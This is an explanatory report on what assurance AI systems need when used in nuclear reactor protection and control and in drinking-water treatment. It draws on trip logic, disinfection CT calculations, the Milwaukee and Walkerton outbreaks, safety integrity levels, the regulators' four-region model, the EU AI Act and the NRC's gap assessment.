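# AI in nuclear safety monitoring and water treatment: what assurance it needs

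## How reactors and waterworks are kept within safe limits, and what AI does in them

Nuclear power stations and drinking-water works must both keep a few physical quantities within fixed limits at all times, because people may be hurt if they go outside them. These quantities include temperature, pressure and the rate of the nuclear reaction in a reactor, and the clarity of the water and the amount of disinfectant left in it in a waterworks. Operators and researchers in both industries now use artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast readings, find faulty sensors, choose chemical doses and, in some places, move valves or control rods. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in such a system before and during its use. How much assurance a system needs depends a good deal on the older equipment around it.

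### From sensor to shutdown in a reactor

A reactor produces heat by splitting atoms in its fuel, and a coolant, usually water, carries the heat away. The fuel rods stay intact as long as the heat leaves about as fast as the fuel produces it. Operators therefore watch the neutron power (the rate of fission, estimated from the neutrons that reach detectors), the coolant's flow and pressure, and the temperature of the fuel. Power reactors generally have no thermometers inside the fuel, so computers calculate from other readings how close the fuel is to overheating. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers a large pressurised-water design, lists two such calculated quantities among those that can trigger a shutdown: the heat output per unit length of fuel rod, and the margin left before a film of steam coats a rod and traps its heat.

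A safety limit is a value that a measured or calculated quantity must not cross if people are to stay protected. Two systems keep a reactor within its safety limits. The control system holds the process near its target values in normal running, for instance by moving control rods or changing the speed of pumps. The protection system is separate and acts only when a reading reaches a preset limit. Engineers call each such occasion a demand. Operators in the control room work mostly with the control system, reading its displays, answering alarms and changing its targets. They can also shut the reactor down by hand, but the protection system acts automatically.

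The *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, a training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how a reactor shuts down automatically, or trips. Four sensors measure the coolant pressure, each with its own power supply and cable route. Each sends its signal to a bistable, an electronic switch that turns its output off when the signal reaches a single adjustable set point, which is 2,385 pounds per square inch in the manual's example. One bistable alone cannot trip the reactor, but when two of the four have turned off their outputs, logic circuits cut the current to the coils that hold the trip breakers closed. The breakers open, the control rod drives lose power, and the rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.

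Two complete sets of logic circuits run in parallel, each with its own breaker, and either breaker alone can shut down the reactor. Loss of power, the most likely fault, also pushes the plant towards a safe state, in which staff can leave it without harm to anyone. A reactor that has just shut down is not quite in that state, because radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel and the plant has to keep cooling it.

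The two-out-of-four vote guards against both a channel that misses a real danger and one that raises a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel independently fails to respond one time in a hundred. The vote misses a real danger only if at least three channels fail together, and the chance of that is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million. This gain depends on the channels failing independently. A common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards at once, removes it. Four copies of one trained model, reading the same data, would all make the same errors.

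The same worry explains why designers keep control and protection apart. A fault in the control system can create the need for a trip, and if it also disabled the protection system, nothing would be left to respond. The separation is incomplete because control systems often use readings from protection sensors. Suppose one pressure sensor sticks at a low value. The control system, fed by that sensor, raises the real pressure, while the stuck channel keeps showing a low reading and never signals for a trip. The design that the NRC describes has to survive this and one further independent failure. With two channels lost, the two that remain can still trip the reactor. Isolation amplifiers pass the sensor signal to the control system, and no signal sent out returns to the protection cabinets.

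### From river to tap

Treatment of river or lake water begins with coagulation, in which the waterworks adds a chemical, often an aluminium or iron salt, that makes fine particles stick together. Slow stirring builds them into larger clumps, which settle in a basin, and filters catch most of what is left. Disinfection, usually with chlorine, then kills or inactivates germs that got through the filters. For surface water, the Government of Ontario's *Procedure for Disinfection of Drinking Water in Ontario* sets a minimum of chemically assisted filtration and disinfection, or treatment that is at least as effective.

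Turbidity, the cloudiness from suspended particles, is the usual measure of how well the stages before disinfection are working. Particles can shelter germs from the chlorine, and a jump in turbidity after the filters suggests that germs may be getting through too. The right dose of coagulant changes with the river water, and the effects of a wrong dose can take a long time to show. At the plant that Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied, changing the dose alters the pressure on the filter membrane within 30 minutes, but too much coagulant can also make the filter less efficient over months.

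The chlorine residual is the concentration that remains in the water after some of the chlorine has reacted. US regulations, in eCFR's *§ 141.72 Disinfection*, do not allow the residual in water entering the pipe network to stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A residual alone does not prove that the germs are dead, though, because chlorine needs time to work. Engineers therefore calculate CT, the concentration of disinfectant multiplied by the contact time:

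CT = C × T

Here C is the residual in milligrams per litre and T is the time in minutes that the water is in contact with the disinfectant, both taken at the hour of highest flow. US rules require treatment to remove or inactivate 99.9% of the parasite *Giardia* and 99.99% of viruses. The CT required for chlorine to do this depends on the water's temperature and acidity.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking Technical Guidance Manual* (2020) gives the example of a tank 40 feet across and 30 feet deep, which holds about 282,000 gallons. At 347 gallons a minute, water would take 813 minutes to pass through if it all moved at the same speed. A tank without internal walls lets some of the water flow straight across, so the agency credits it with a tenth of that time, 81.3 minutes. Multiplying this by a residual of 0.8 milligrams per litre gives a CT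 of about 65.

No instrument measures CT or a reactor's steam-film margin directly, and a bad sensor can make the estimate of either wrong without setting off an alarm. If the chlorine sensor in this example reads 0.8 when the true value is 0.6, the real CT is about 49, a quarter less than the operator believes. The operator cannot simply add plenty of chlorine to be safe, because disinfectants and their byproducts carry long-term health risks, which EPA also regulates.

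Waterworks have a weaker counterpart to the reactor trip. Under the eCFR rule, US systems that disinfect without filtering must have either backup equipment with an alarm or an automatic shut-off that stops delivery when the disinfectant residual falls below 0.2 milligrams per litre. The rule requires neither of systems that filter. A state can also reject the shut-off where it would cause an unreasonable risk to health or interfere with firefighting. A reactor trip costs the owner money, but stopping a town's water may disable its hydrants, so a waterworks cannot always reach a safe state by switching off.

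### Controllers and supervisory software

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers, controllers and networks that run physical equipment. Engineers often draw it as a stack of layers known as the Purdue model. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries, matches uses of AI to these layers.

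| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, pumps | Source of training data |
| 1 | Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) | Small trained models that spot anomalies or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory software (SCADA) and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including databases of past readings | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
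| 4–5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office work; analysis of exported plant data |

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a rugged computer that reads a few sensors and controls a pump or valve according to a fixed program. SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition, gathers readings from many such controllers, displays them and sends operators' commands back to the controllers. A reactor's protection system is separate from these systems and sends its status out through isolation devices.

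A model at level 3 that only reads data is much less hazardous than one at the same level whose output is sent to the equipment. *AI Water Treatment Plant*, from South Korea's public water company, K-water, describes a complete loop in which the model's output reaches the equipment. Sensors send readings to SCADA, a trained model computes control values from them, and those values switch the pumps.

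### Three kinds of AI

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Near the equipment, most learned components are predictive models, which estimate a present or future reading from other data. Anomaly detectors are similar, but they compare the expected reading with the sensor's and raise an alert when the two differ too much. Both are well suited to neutron detectors in boiling water reactors. Idaho National Laboratory's *AI Enabled Neutron Flux Calibration And Virtual Calibration In Boiling Water Reactors* (2025) reports that infrequent calibration of these detectors leaves periods of inaccurate readings, and that visibility is lost whenever a detector goes offline. A model's estimate can replace the missing reading or show that an existing one is doubtful.

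In reinforcement learning, a program tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. Trial and error on a live reactor or a town's water supply would be reckless, so developers usually train the program in a simulator or on records of past operation. Janjua and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their waterworks, so they used its operating logs.

Large language models produce text in response to text, and an agent is a program that can use such a model to choose and carry out a series of steps. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA notes, so the same question may get different answers. This variation is harder to accept in a control loop than in an office assistant. Work on language models in nuclear power includes research assistants such as AROMA-GPT, which Texas A&M University (2026) presents as a monitoring and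 advisory tool for advanced reactors. K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop language models for the water sector and frameworks for autonomous plant operation, according to Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025).

### A ladder of four roles

A predictive model that is a convenience in one plant can be a hazard in another, depending on how each plant uses its output. The model may advise people, choose set points for a conventional controller, control equipment directly, or act as a protection system. Each successive role leaves fewer checks between a model error and the physical process.

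The most familiar use of AI in nuclear plants is to advise staff. In 2023 a tool from the company Blue Wave AI Labs flagged sensors in the core of Limerick 2, a US boiling water reactor, as probably out of calibration. Staff took them offline, and the next calibration confirmed that they had been reading wrongly, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *New AI Tools Could Save Constellation Reactor Fleet Millions* (2024). The department gives no count of false alarms, which could do harm by leading staff to switch off sound instruments. An example from water treatment is the forecasting system of Janjua and colleagues, which takes in 480 sensor values every second at a working plant. It controls nothing, but its developers present it as a step towards control.

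When an AI system chooses set points, an ordinary controller still adjusts the valves and pumps to meet them. At the Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology, seven AI models predict the best coagulant dose at one-hour intervals. A digital twin, or simulated waterworks, checks each dose before the real plant uses it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. A non-exhaustive search found no nuclear counterpart.

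Direct control of a reactor has so far been limited to PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes an experiment in which the team first adjusted the power remotely through an automatic digital control loop. The team then added a reinforcement learning model, which ran in software that simulates the reactor's physics. The loop moved an auxiliary control rod to smooth out small fluctuations in power, and nobody on site handled the rods. The loop ran through computers in Idaho and a cloud service in Virginia, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it throughout.

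Success at PUR-1 is weak evidence for a large reactor, because PUR-1 is very different from a power station. NRC guidance for non-power facilities is based on the principle that most of them can keep the risk to the public acceptably small even without separating their protection systems from other systems.

Water treatment has gone much further than nuclear power in letting AI control equipment directly. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) reports that K-water's AI sets valve openings, stirring speeds and chemical doses across 43 plants. A dosing rate that a pump then follows is arguably a set point, so the line between choosing set points and controlling equipment directly is blurred in practice.

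We found no reactor or waterworks in which a machine-learning component provides the protection. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), comes closest, listing AI-optimised control and protection algorithms as a possible use. The regulators place this use in the most demanding of their four categories, where a failure could seriously affect safety and people may not have time to check the output before it takes effect.

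The three regulators also distinguish automation from autonomy, and a system's place on the ladder doesn't determine which it has. Automation follows preset rules to perform a specific task. Autonomy lets a system respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* bases the distinction on training. In an autonomous system, an algorithm trained on data determines both when to act and what to do. A reactor trip needs nobody's consent, but it is still automation because engineers fixed the trigger and the response beforehand.

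The NRC plan grades AI from level 0 to level 4 by how much people take part. At level 2, a person vets the algorithm's recommendations and carries them out. At level 3, the algorithm decides while a person supervises, and at level 4 nobody intervenes. An old-fashioned trip circuit is at level 0, even though it works with no human in the loop. Following an executive order of 29 September 2026, the NRC is replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications, but the new term refers to the same technologies.

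### Why learned components are hard to assure

A pressure bistable has one specified behaviour, which is to switch off at 2,385 pounds per square inch. A technician can check it by feeding in a rising test signal and watching a lamp go out at the right value. For a trained dosing model, engineers can specify the result they want, such as clear water after settling, but the rule that turns turbidity, acidity, temperature and conductivity into a dose exists only as a structure fitted to past data. A reviewer therefore cannot compare the program with the requirement line by line. CISA warns that when the model makes a mistake, the cause may be hard to diagnose and the system hard to audit.

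Trained models also make errors on inputs unlike those they learned from, often with no outward sign. K-water builds its process models on one to three years of data, according to Shin. A three-year record has only about a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of including a flood of a size that comes once in ten years on average, and the dose matters most during such a flood. Reactor accidents are rarer still, so operating records contain very little of the data a protective model most needs. Regulators, plant operators and technologists met this problem in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency exercise on AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that they suggested tight boundaries to stop an application from operating outside the conditions of its training. Such boundaries help with a reading that is plainly out of range,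 but an unusual combination of ordinary readings is harder to catch.

The remaining difficulty is drift, a model's loss of accuracy as the plant, its sensors or its inputs move away from the training data. The waterworks that Janjua and colleagues studied has several sources of drift. In winter, clean water flows in under the river ice. The spring thaw brings a surge of sediment and organic matter, and summer rain can bring more. Sensor readings shift as the sensors get dirty, and again when staff clean them. The team found that a model that kept learning from new readings predicted better than one that stopped learning before deployment.

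Continual learning is therefore an attractive way to deal with drift, but it makes assurance harder because the model keeps changing after it has been tested. Freezing the model avoids this problem, but the model then gradually fits the river less well. Staff may not be able to tell that drift has begun. When a prediction and a sensor reading differ, either the model or the sensor may have drifted. At Limerick, it took a separate calibration to find out which.

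## How the consequences of failure set the requirements

People who want AI to run plants and people who want to keep it out agree that the worse a failure would be, and the harder to undo, the stronger the evidence a plant should have before it relies on the equipment. If a model forecasts next month's chlorine order, an error may only cause an awkward delivery, but if the same model sets tonight's dose, an error can make a town ill. US nuclear regulations apply this principle to whole reactors, which are expected to have an "extremely low probability" of accidents that release significant amounts of radioactive material (quoted in Carte, 2024, *NRC R&D Grants*).

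The harm from a failure depends on how many people it affects, how long the damage lasts, how fast the failure develops, whether anyone notices in time, and whether the plant has a safe state to fall back on. Reactors and waterworks differ on all of these, and a waterworks failure is not always the less harmful one.

### What happens after a plant stops

Decay heat fades slowly after a reactor trip. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives it as roughly 7% of the earlier power just after shutdown, 2% after an hour and 1% after a day. Other common estimates are lower, at 6.5%, 1.5% and 0.4%. A day after shutdown, a reactor that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat therefore still produces between 4 and 10 megawatts, enough to boil away about 6 to 16 tonnes of water an hour.

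At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three reactors that were running on 11 March 2011 shut down automatically when the earthquake struck. The earthquake also cut the outside power supply, and diesel generators took over. About 40 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the generators and their switchgear, and the reactors lost the power they needed for cooling. The Congressional Research Service's *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster* says unit 3 lost its high-pressure water supply after about 36 hours and then went without cooling for nearly seven more hours. That was long enough to uncover the core and severely damage the fuel.

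The safe state for a reactor is shut down and cooled, and the cooling has to continue for days. An AI system that controls only cooling pumps, or that decides how often staff service the diesel generators, may therefore matter as much to safety as one that moves control rods.

Stopping a waterworks creates a different problem because customers keep drawing water. The 282,000-gallon tank in EPA's example would empty in about 13.5 hours at 347 gallons a minute, or sooner if firefighters used the hydrants. Storage varies widely between real systems. Once it runs out, pressure in the pipes falls, and dirty water can flow in through leaks and bad connections.

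*Surveillance for Waterborne-Disease Outbreaks* (Kramer, Herwaldt and colleagues) describes a Tennessee prison that used drinking water to cool the seals of a waste-water pump. When pressure in the drinking-water line dropped, waste water probably flowed back into it. Investigators later found 581 *Giardia* cysts per litre in the tap water, and 110 of 424 stool samples tested positive. Stopping a town's supply can also lower the pressure, so it is a safe response only if the town has another source or enough storage to keep the pressure up.

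### Illness as the first alarm

Loss of cooling at a reactor normally shows up on instruments within minutes, although at Fukushima the flood also cut power to a control room. Contaminated water can look and taste normal, so the first sign of trouble may be an influx of hospital patients.

In the spring of 1993 the parasite *Cryptosporidium*, which chlorine hardly affects, passed through the filters of a water treatment plant in Milwaukee, Wisconsin. Kramer and colleagues give the official estimates of 403,000 people ill and 4,400 hospitalised, making this the largest documented outbreak of waterborne disease in the United States. The illness estimate comes from a telephone survey in which 26% of people in five counties reported watery diarrhoea, against a background rate of about 0.5%. The investigators' account in the National Academies' *Lessons from Waterborne Disease Outbreaks* attributes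 69 deaths to the outbreak, mostly among people with HIV or AIDS.

Several causes combined. Snowmelt and record rain overloaded the sewers, and unusual winds probably pushed the dirty water towards the plant's intake in Lake Michigan. The plant had switched to a new coagulant six months earlier, and staff had little experience of adjusting the dose when turbidity rose. To save on chemicals, the plant also recycled the water it used to clean its filters, which returned trapped contaminants to the start of the process. Create Digital, an engineering magazine, quotes the investigators' finding that a monitor meant to help operators set the coagulant dose was incorrectly installed and out of use.

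The plant's own records showed a rise in turbidity. Its treated water had not exceeded 0.4 nephelometric turbidity units (NTU) in ten years, but from 23 March the daily maximum was at least 0.45, and it peaked at 1.7 on 28 and 30 March. Staff took readings every eight hours, the minimum the authorities required, and the water met every state and federal standard then in force. Few people at the time thought of turbidity as a sign of parasites. The health department heard on 5 April that many people were missing school and work. On the evening of 7 April, 15 days after the first large rise, the mayor told residents to boil their water. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) concluded that the water-quality standards were inadequate to detect the outbreak.

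Faster reporting by doctors would have had limited benefit. Short-term visitors to Milwaukee fell ill a median of seven days after they arrived, so an alarm based on patients would still have come about a week late.

A dosing model would have had much the same difficulty as the staff, because its training data would have covered ten years of clear treated water, nearly all of it produced with the old coagulant, and no spring as wet as that one.

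Milwaukee's staff followed rules that were too weak, whereas the operators in Walkerton, an Ontario town of 4,800 people, broke rules that would probably have protected the town. In May 2000, seven people died there, more than 2,300 fell ill, and 27 developed a dangerous kidney condition. In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002) found that heavy rain had carried bacteria from farm manure into a shallow well on or soon after 12 May.

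Ontario's guidelines called for a chlorine residual of 0.5 milligrams per litre after 15 minutes of contact, which is a CT of 7.5. O'Connor concluded that this residual would have killed substantially more than 99% of the bacteria. The operators routinely added too little chlorine, and the contamination used up what they did add. A daily measurement would very probably have revealed the problem, but for more than 20 years staff had skipped the test on most days and recorded made-up values in the log. On 17 May a laboratory told the general manager that samples contained *E. coli*. He kept this from health officials, who issued a warning on 21 May after a hospital confirmed the bacterium in a patient. If he had told them when they asked on 19 May, 300 to 400 people would probably have escaped illness.

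A model trained on Walkerton's logs would have learned from the invented values in them. Its predictions might have matched the records closely even while the well had no effective disinfection.

O'Connor concluded that continuous monitors for chlorine and turbidity would have prevented the outbreak. He assumed they would have come with an alarm and probably an automatic shut-off, because nobody staffed the well at night and the town had two other wells. But a shut-off protects people only if the backup supply is safe. One of the other wells ran without any chlorination for more than four days that week, though it wasn't the source of the outbreak.

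Monitoring can miss contamination. An outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* infection in the Las Vegas area lasted about seven months, and investigators did not suspect the drinking water until the outbreak was over. Kramer and colleagues report that the treated water's turbidity had averaged less than 0.1 NTU and had not risen noticeably. For plants at high risk, the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends an additional disinfection stage, such as ozone or ultraviolet light, which protects people even when instruments do not detect the parasite.

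The outbreaks in Milwaukee and Walkerton caused more early deaths than the radiation from Fukushima, which killed no one immediately. But contamination from Fukushima forced up to 100,000 people from their homes and left large areas of land uninhabitable, while a town can flush its pipes within days or weeks. That difference in lasting damage is a good reason for stricter nuclear requirements, but it doesn't make errors in water treatment minor.

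### From consequences to failure rates

Engineers in many industries turn a judgement about consequences into a number. For a protection system, the number is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when a demand occurs. Suppose that demands arise *d* times a year and that the protection fails independently of whatever caused the demand. Harmful events then happen *h* times a year:

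h = d × pfd

If disinfection at a waterworks breaks down once in ten years, and its owner will tolerate unsafe water reaching customers once in 5,000 years, the automatic shut-off needs a pfd of at most 0.002. If the same plant served a much larger city, unsafe water would reach more people, so the owner might tolerate it only once in 50,000 years. The required pfd would then fall to 0.0002, even though the equipment and the fault are the same.

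A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades in industrial safety standards, each tied to a range of tolerable failure rates. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, sets these ranges:

| SIL | Pfd, where demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
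| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

The shut-off in the example would need SIL 2 for the town and SIL 3 for the city. A model that adjusts the chlorine dose all day acts continuously, so the hourly rates would apply if a safety argument relied on it. Even SIL 1 would then allow at most one dangerous failure in about 11 years of running.

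For hardware, engineers can estimate these rates from records of how often parts wear out or break. Ordinary software fails because of design mistakes, not wear, so the standard prescribes stricter methods of specification, coding and review at each higher level. Neither approach fits a learned component well, because it has no line-by-line design to review. CNSC, ONR and NRC wrote in 2024 that no method existed to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. An engineer can therefore work out the SIL that a learned component would need but has no accepted way to show that the component meets it. Experts dispute how far testing could provide that evidence.

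### Nuclear classes and water limits

The nuclear industry also sorts equipment by what it does in an accident. The international standard IEC 61226 has three categories:

- Category A functions play the principal part in preventing an accident from having unacceptable consequences. Tripping the reactor is the standard example.
- Category B functions support them, for instance by bringing a plant that is already under control to a lasting safe state.
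- Category C functions play an indirect part, as some monitoring and warning equipment does.

Equipment in a higher category must meet stricter rules for design and checking. IEC 60880 covers category A software, and IEC 62138 covers software in categories B and C.

The United States has long classified nuclear plant equipment mainly by whether it is "safety-related". Equipment is safety-related if, during and after an accident the plant is designed to withstand, the plant relies on it to keep the coolant system intact, to shut the reactor down and keep it shut down, or to prevent or limit serious radiation exposure off site. A broader group counts as "important to safety", but the strictest rules apply to safety-related equipment.

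Both schemes classify systems by function, regardless of technology. If a neural network replaced the bistables that trip a reactor on high pressure, it would fall into the same category and have to meet requirements written for equipment whose behaviour an engineer can specify in advance.

Drinking-water law has no real counterpart to these classes. The nearest thing is the critical control point, which waterworks borrowed from the food industry. It is a treatment step at which staff can control a hazard that might otherwise reach consumers. For each one, the waterworks chooses something to measure, sets a limit, and decides beforehand what staff will do if a reading crosses it. The usual examples are filtration, where the measurement is turbidity, and disinfection, where it is chlorine residual.

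The law sets some of the limits. US plants with conventional filters must keep the turbidity of their combined filtered water at or below 0.3 NTU in 95% of each month's readings and never above 1 NTU. They must also monitor each filter continuously and record its turbidity every 15 minutes. Milwaukee's peaks of 1.7 NTU would break today's 1 NTU limit, and staff would probably learn of them within the hour. For disinfection, the limits are the minimum residual and the required CT. In Ontario, the Walkerton inquiry's *Part One Recommendations* called for continuous chlorine and turbidity monitors on wells that surface water can reach.

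These rules cover the quality of the water and how often it is measured. They generally don't limit how often the dosing system may fail, so a waterworks can put an AI system in charge of dosing without meeting any pfd or SIL target. This is partly offset by the fact that the dosing system is in constant use and its failures show up in the water, whereas a reactor's protection system may go years without a real demand. However, checking the water against a limit catches a failure only after it has begun, and only if the measurement is sound and someone responds.

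### The four-region model

SILs and safety classes grade how serious a failure would be, but they don't account for how much time people have to catch an AI system's mistake. CNSC, ONR and NRC combine both considerations in a chart. One axis shows how much an AI failure would affect safety or security. The other shows the AI's autonomy, from helping people decide to acting under supervision or alone.

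| Region | Effect of an AI failure | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Little or none | Helps people decide | Maintenance adviser for ordinary equipment |
| Two | Little or none | Acts under supervision or alone | Automatic heating of the site's offices |
| Three | Could be serious | Helps people decide | Tool for designing safety systems |
| Four | Could be serious | Acts under supervision or alone | Protection algorithm; chlorine-dose optimiser |

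The regulators wrote only about nuclear sites, so applying their model to the chlorine-dose optimiser extends it. The optimiser belongs in region four if it controls the dosing pump directly, because water with too little chlorine can leave the plant before anyone checks the dose. If it only recommends a dose, and staff have time to compare the recommendation with an independent reading, it belongs in region three.

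The regulators use a tool similar to the maintenance adviser to show how a harmless-looking system can affect safety. In their example, an AI system studies maintenance records for a reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, and each turbine trip may force a reactor trip. This increases *d*, the number of demands in the formula above. If *d* doubles, so does the expected number of accidents, even though the protection system hasn't changed. An adviser on the maintenance of safety systems themselves belongs in region three from the start.

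In region three, people have time to check the AI's output before they act on it. The danger is that they miss an error. A design tool might leave a flaw in a safety system that stays hidden until the first real demand on the system, so the regulators want a robust check of every output. If several plants use the same tool, they may all inherit the same flaw, which is a common-cause failure spread across sites.

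A protection algorithm leaves no time for a person to make such a check, so the regulators see only two ways to ensure safety. Either the AI itself must work properly, or sturdier equipment must contain the harm when it fails.

The first option is hard to demonstrate because there is no accepted way to measure an AI component's failure rate. The regulators therefore suggest that a system's integrity may have to come from its architecture, with conventional equipment limiting what the AI can do. One way to do this is with a runtime guard, a simple, separately verified mechanism that checks or overrides an AI's output while the plant runs. For the chlorine optimiser, a guard could reject any dose outside a fixed range and stop the water supply when a sensor that the optimiser does not use shows too little chlorine. A waterworks might argue that a good enough guard makes the optimiser's errors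 harmless and so moves the optimiser to region two, but it would then have to prove that the guard is good enough.

Containment works less well for a protection algorithm, which is usually the last automatic barrier. Another protection system would have to back it up, and the plant's owner might reasonably question the benefit of using AI. The regulators accept that in some applications no conventional equipment could take over effectively, and that using AI would be very hard to justify where the consequences of failure are very high.

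### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies the same principle with a much coarser scale. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it classes AI as high-risk when it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act imposes duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight for high-risk systems. It does not divide these systems into grades like the four SILs, so the same general duties apply to a pressure monitor in a village and one in a capital city.

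Much depends on what counts as a safety component. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, describes a safety component as one that directly protects the infrastructure or people's health and safety but is not needed for the infrastructure to function. It gives water pressure monitoring systems as an example. An AI system that monitors the chlorine residual and triggers a shut-off seems to fit. A dose optimiser is harder to classify because a waterworks cannot function without dosing, yet the optimiser's failure might do more harm than the monitor's.

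McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* says the route to high-risk status is narrow under the European Commission's draft guidelines, because a system must meet several conditions at once. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says that keeping a person in charge does not take a system out of the high-risk class, because the class depends on the system's intended purpose. In the nuclear regulators' model, by contrast, human involvement can move a system from one region to another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

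The infrastructure entry does not mention nuclear plants. Its plain wording seems to cover the safety components of a nuclear power station, because the station helps to supply electricity. Lawyers could argue that it does not, because a reactor's protection system exists mainly to contain radiation and Europe regulates nuclear safety under a separate treaty, Euratom. The question appears to be unsettled. A research reactor that sells no power would probably fall outside the entry, even though an accident there could hurt people.

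The high-risk duties for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Until then, a European waterworks can start using a safety component that uses machine learning without meeting those duties, though the water it supplies must still meet the legal limits.

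## The view that existing rules can cover AI, and the view that AI should stay out

In the 1980s, owners of nuclear plants began to replace analogue circuits with computers. Regulators added software standards to the existing rules for safety equipment, rather than writing a separate law for computers, and judged each new system on its merits. People who trust the existing rules expect regulators to treat AI the same way. They see it as another kind of digital equipment, and they think regulators can fill the gaps with guidance because most rules don't name a technology.

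Critics who want AI kept out reply that the software standards work only because engineers can read a program and predict what it will do. Nobody can yet do that for a sizeable learned component.

### What the software standards require

According to NRC's *Draft Safety Evaluation* of a sensor-monitoring method, US regulations require protection systems to meet IEEE 603, a general standard for nuclear safety systems, if the plant's owner applied for a licence on or after 13 May 1999. A companion standard, IEEE 7-4.3.2, adds criteria for computers. IEC 60880, an international standard, covers many of the same topics. None of the three bans learned components outright, but such components fit some of the requirements badly.

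Quality assurance is the oldest of these requirements. Appendix B of the main US reactor regulations requires owners to control design, purchasing, testing and records for safety-related equipment. A learned component's behavior depends on its training data at least as much as on its code, so the owner would have to show where the data came from and who checked it. Orderly records can still contain false data, as Walkerton's log of invented chlorine readings did. An owner who buys a general-purpose language model usually can't get its training records.

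The standards also call for verification, in which engineers trace each requirement to a part of the program and to a test, and an independent team checks their work. Engineers can verify the code that does a neural network's arithmetic, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training. No single weight corresponds to a requirement, and a network can be badly trained even if its code has no errors.

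Configuration control means that staff know which version is running and assess every change before they install it. This works well for a frozen model. If a dosing model is retrained every month, staff must assess twelve versions a year, and a model that learns continuously has no fixed version to approve.

Designers of protection software also keep it simple and avoid features that make its timing hard to predict. Engineers can work out how long a small frozen network will take to run, because it carries out the same sequence of arithmetic every time. But a reviewer can count those operations without learning why an unusual set of readings produces a particular answer. Large language models are hard to predict in both their timing and their answers.

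Diversity protects against common-cause failure by giving two safeguards different designs. But two teams could build quite different networks and still train them on the same plant's records, with the same gaps. A diverse backup for a learned component would therefore probably have to be one that is not trained on data.

Separation is harder to maintain because models tend to become more accurate as they take in more signals, which gives developers a reason to connect them to equipment that designers deliberately kept apart. A one-way link solves this for a model used only for monitoring, but not for one whose output has to return to the protection system.

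Most of these demands apply to safety-related systems. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria*, a review of rules for AI in nuclear plants, found that all current uses were in applications not related to safety. The case for existing rules is therefore based on easier examples than the ones that worry critics.

### The NRC's gap assessment

The most thorough assessment of whether the rules fit AI is one that the Southwest Research Institute did for the NRC, which published it in October 2024. It covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting the regulations. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the institute asked whether AI could be used within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow AI, and whether it gave adequate guidance for evaluating AI. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides,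 fewer than one in seven, and sorted them into eight groups.

| Gap | What the guides assume or leave out |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that an operator or technician does the task |
| Special computations | There is too little guidance for judging a calculation made with AI |
| Testing before operation | AI in safety systems would need full tests, including tests of malfunctions and fail-safe design; any AI would need security tests |
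| Habitable control rooms | The advice protects people in the room, whereas an autonomous plant might need advice on protecting equipment |
| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guides assume that people carry out routine checks; this group contains the most guides |
| Safety-related software | Existing guides are adequate for AI but may need a supplement |
| Radiation safety | Only certified professionals may do some tasks that a language model could take on |
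| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train on controls that AI normally works, or have a switch to take over |

The regulations themselves presented fewer obstacles. Most require an action without requiring that a human perform it. They also leave the method of calculation open, except that models of emergency core cooling and of how easily reactor steel fractures must be based on physics. An owner could not simply replace those models with a neural network trained on past results.

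In November 2026 the NRC still described its framework as generally sufficient for AI, and said more guidance might help in some specific areas. This is the best evidence for the view that existing rules can cover AI.

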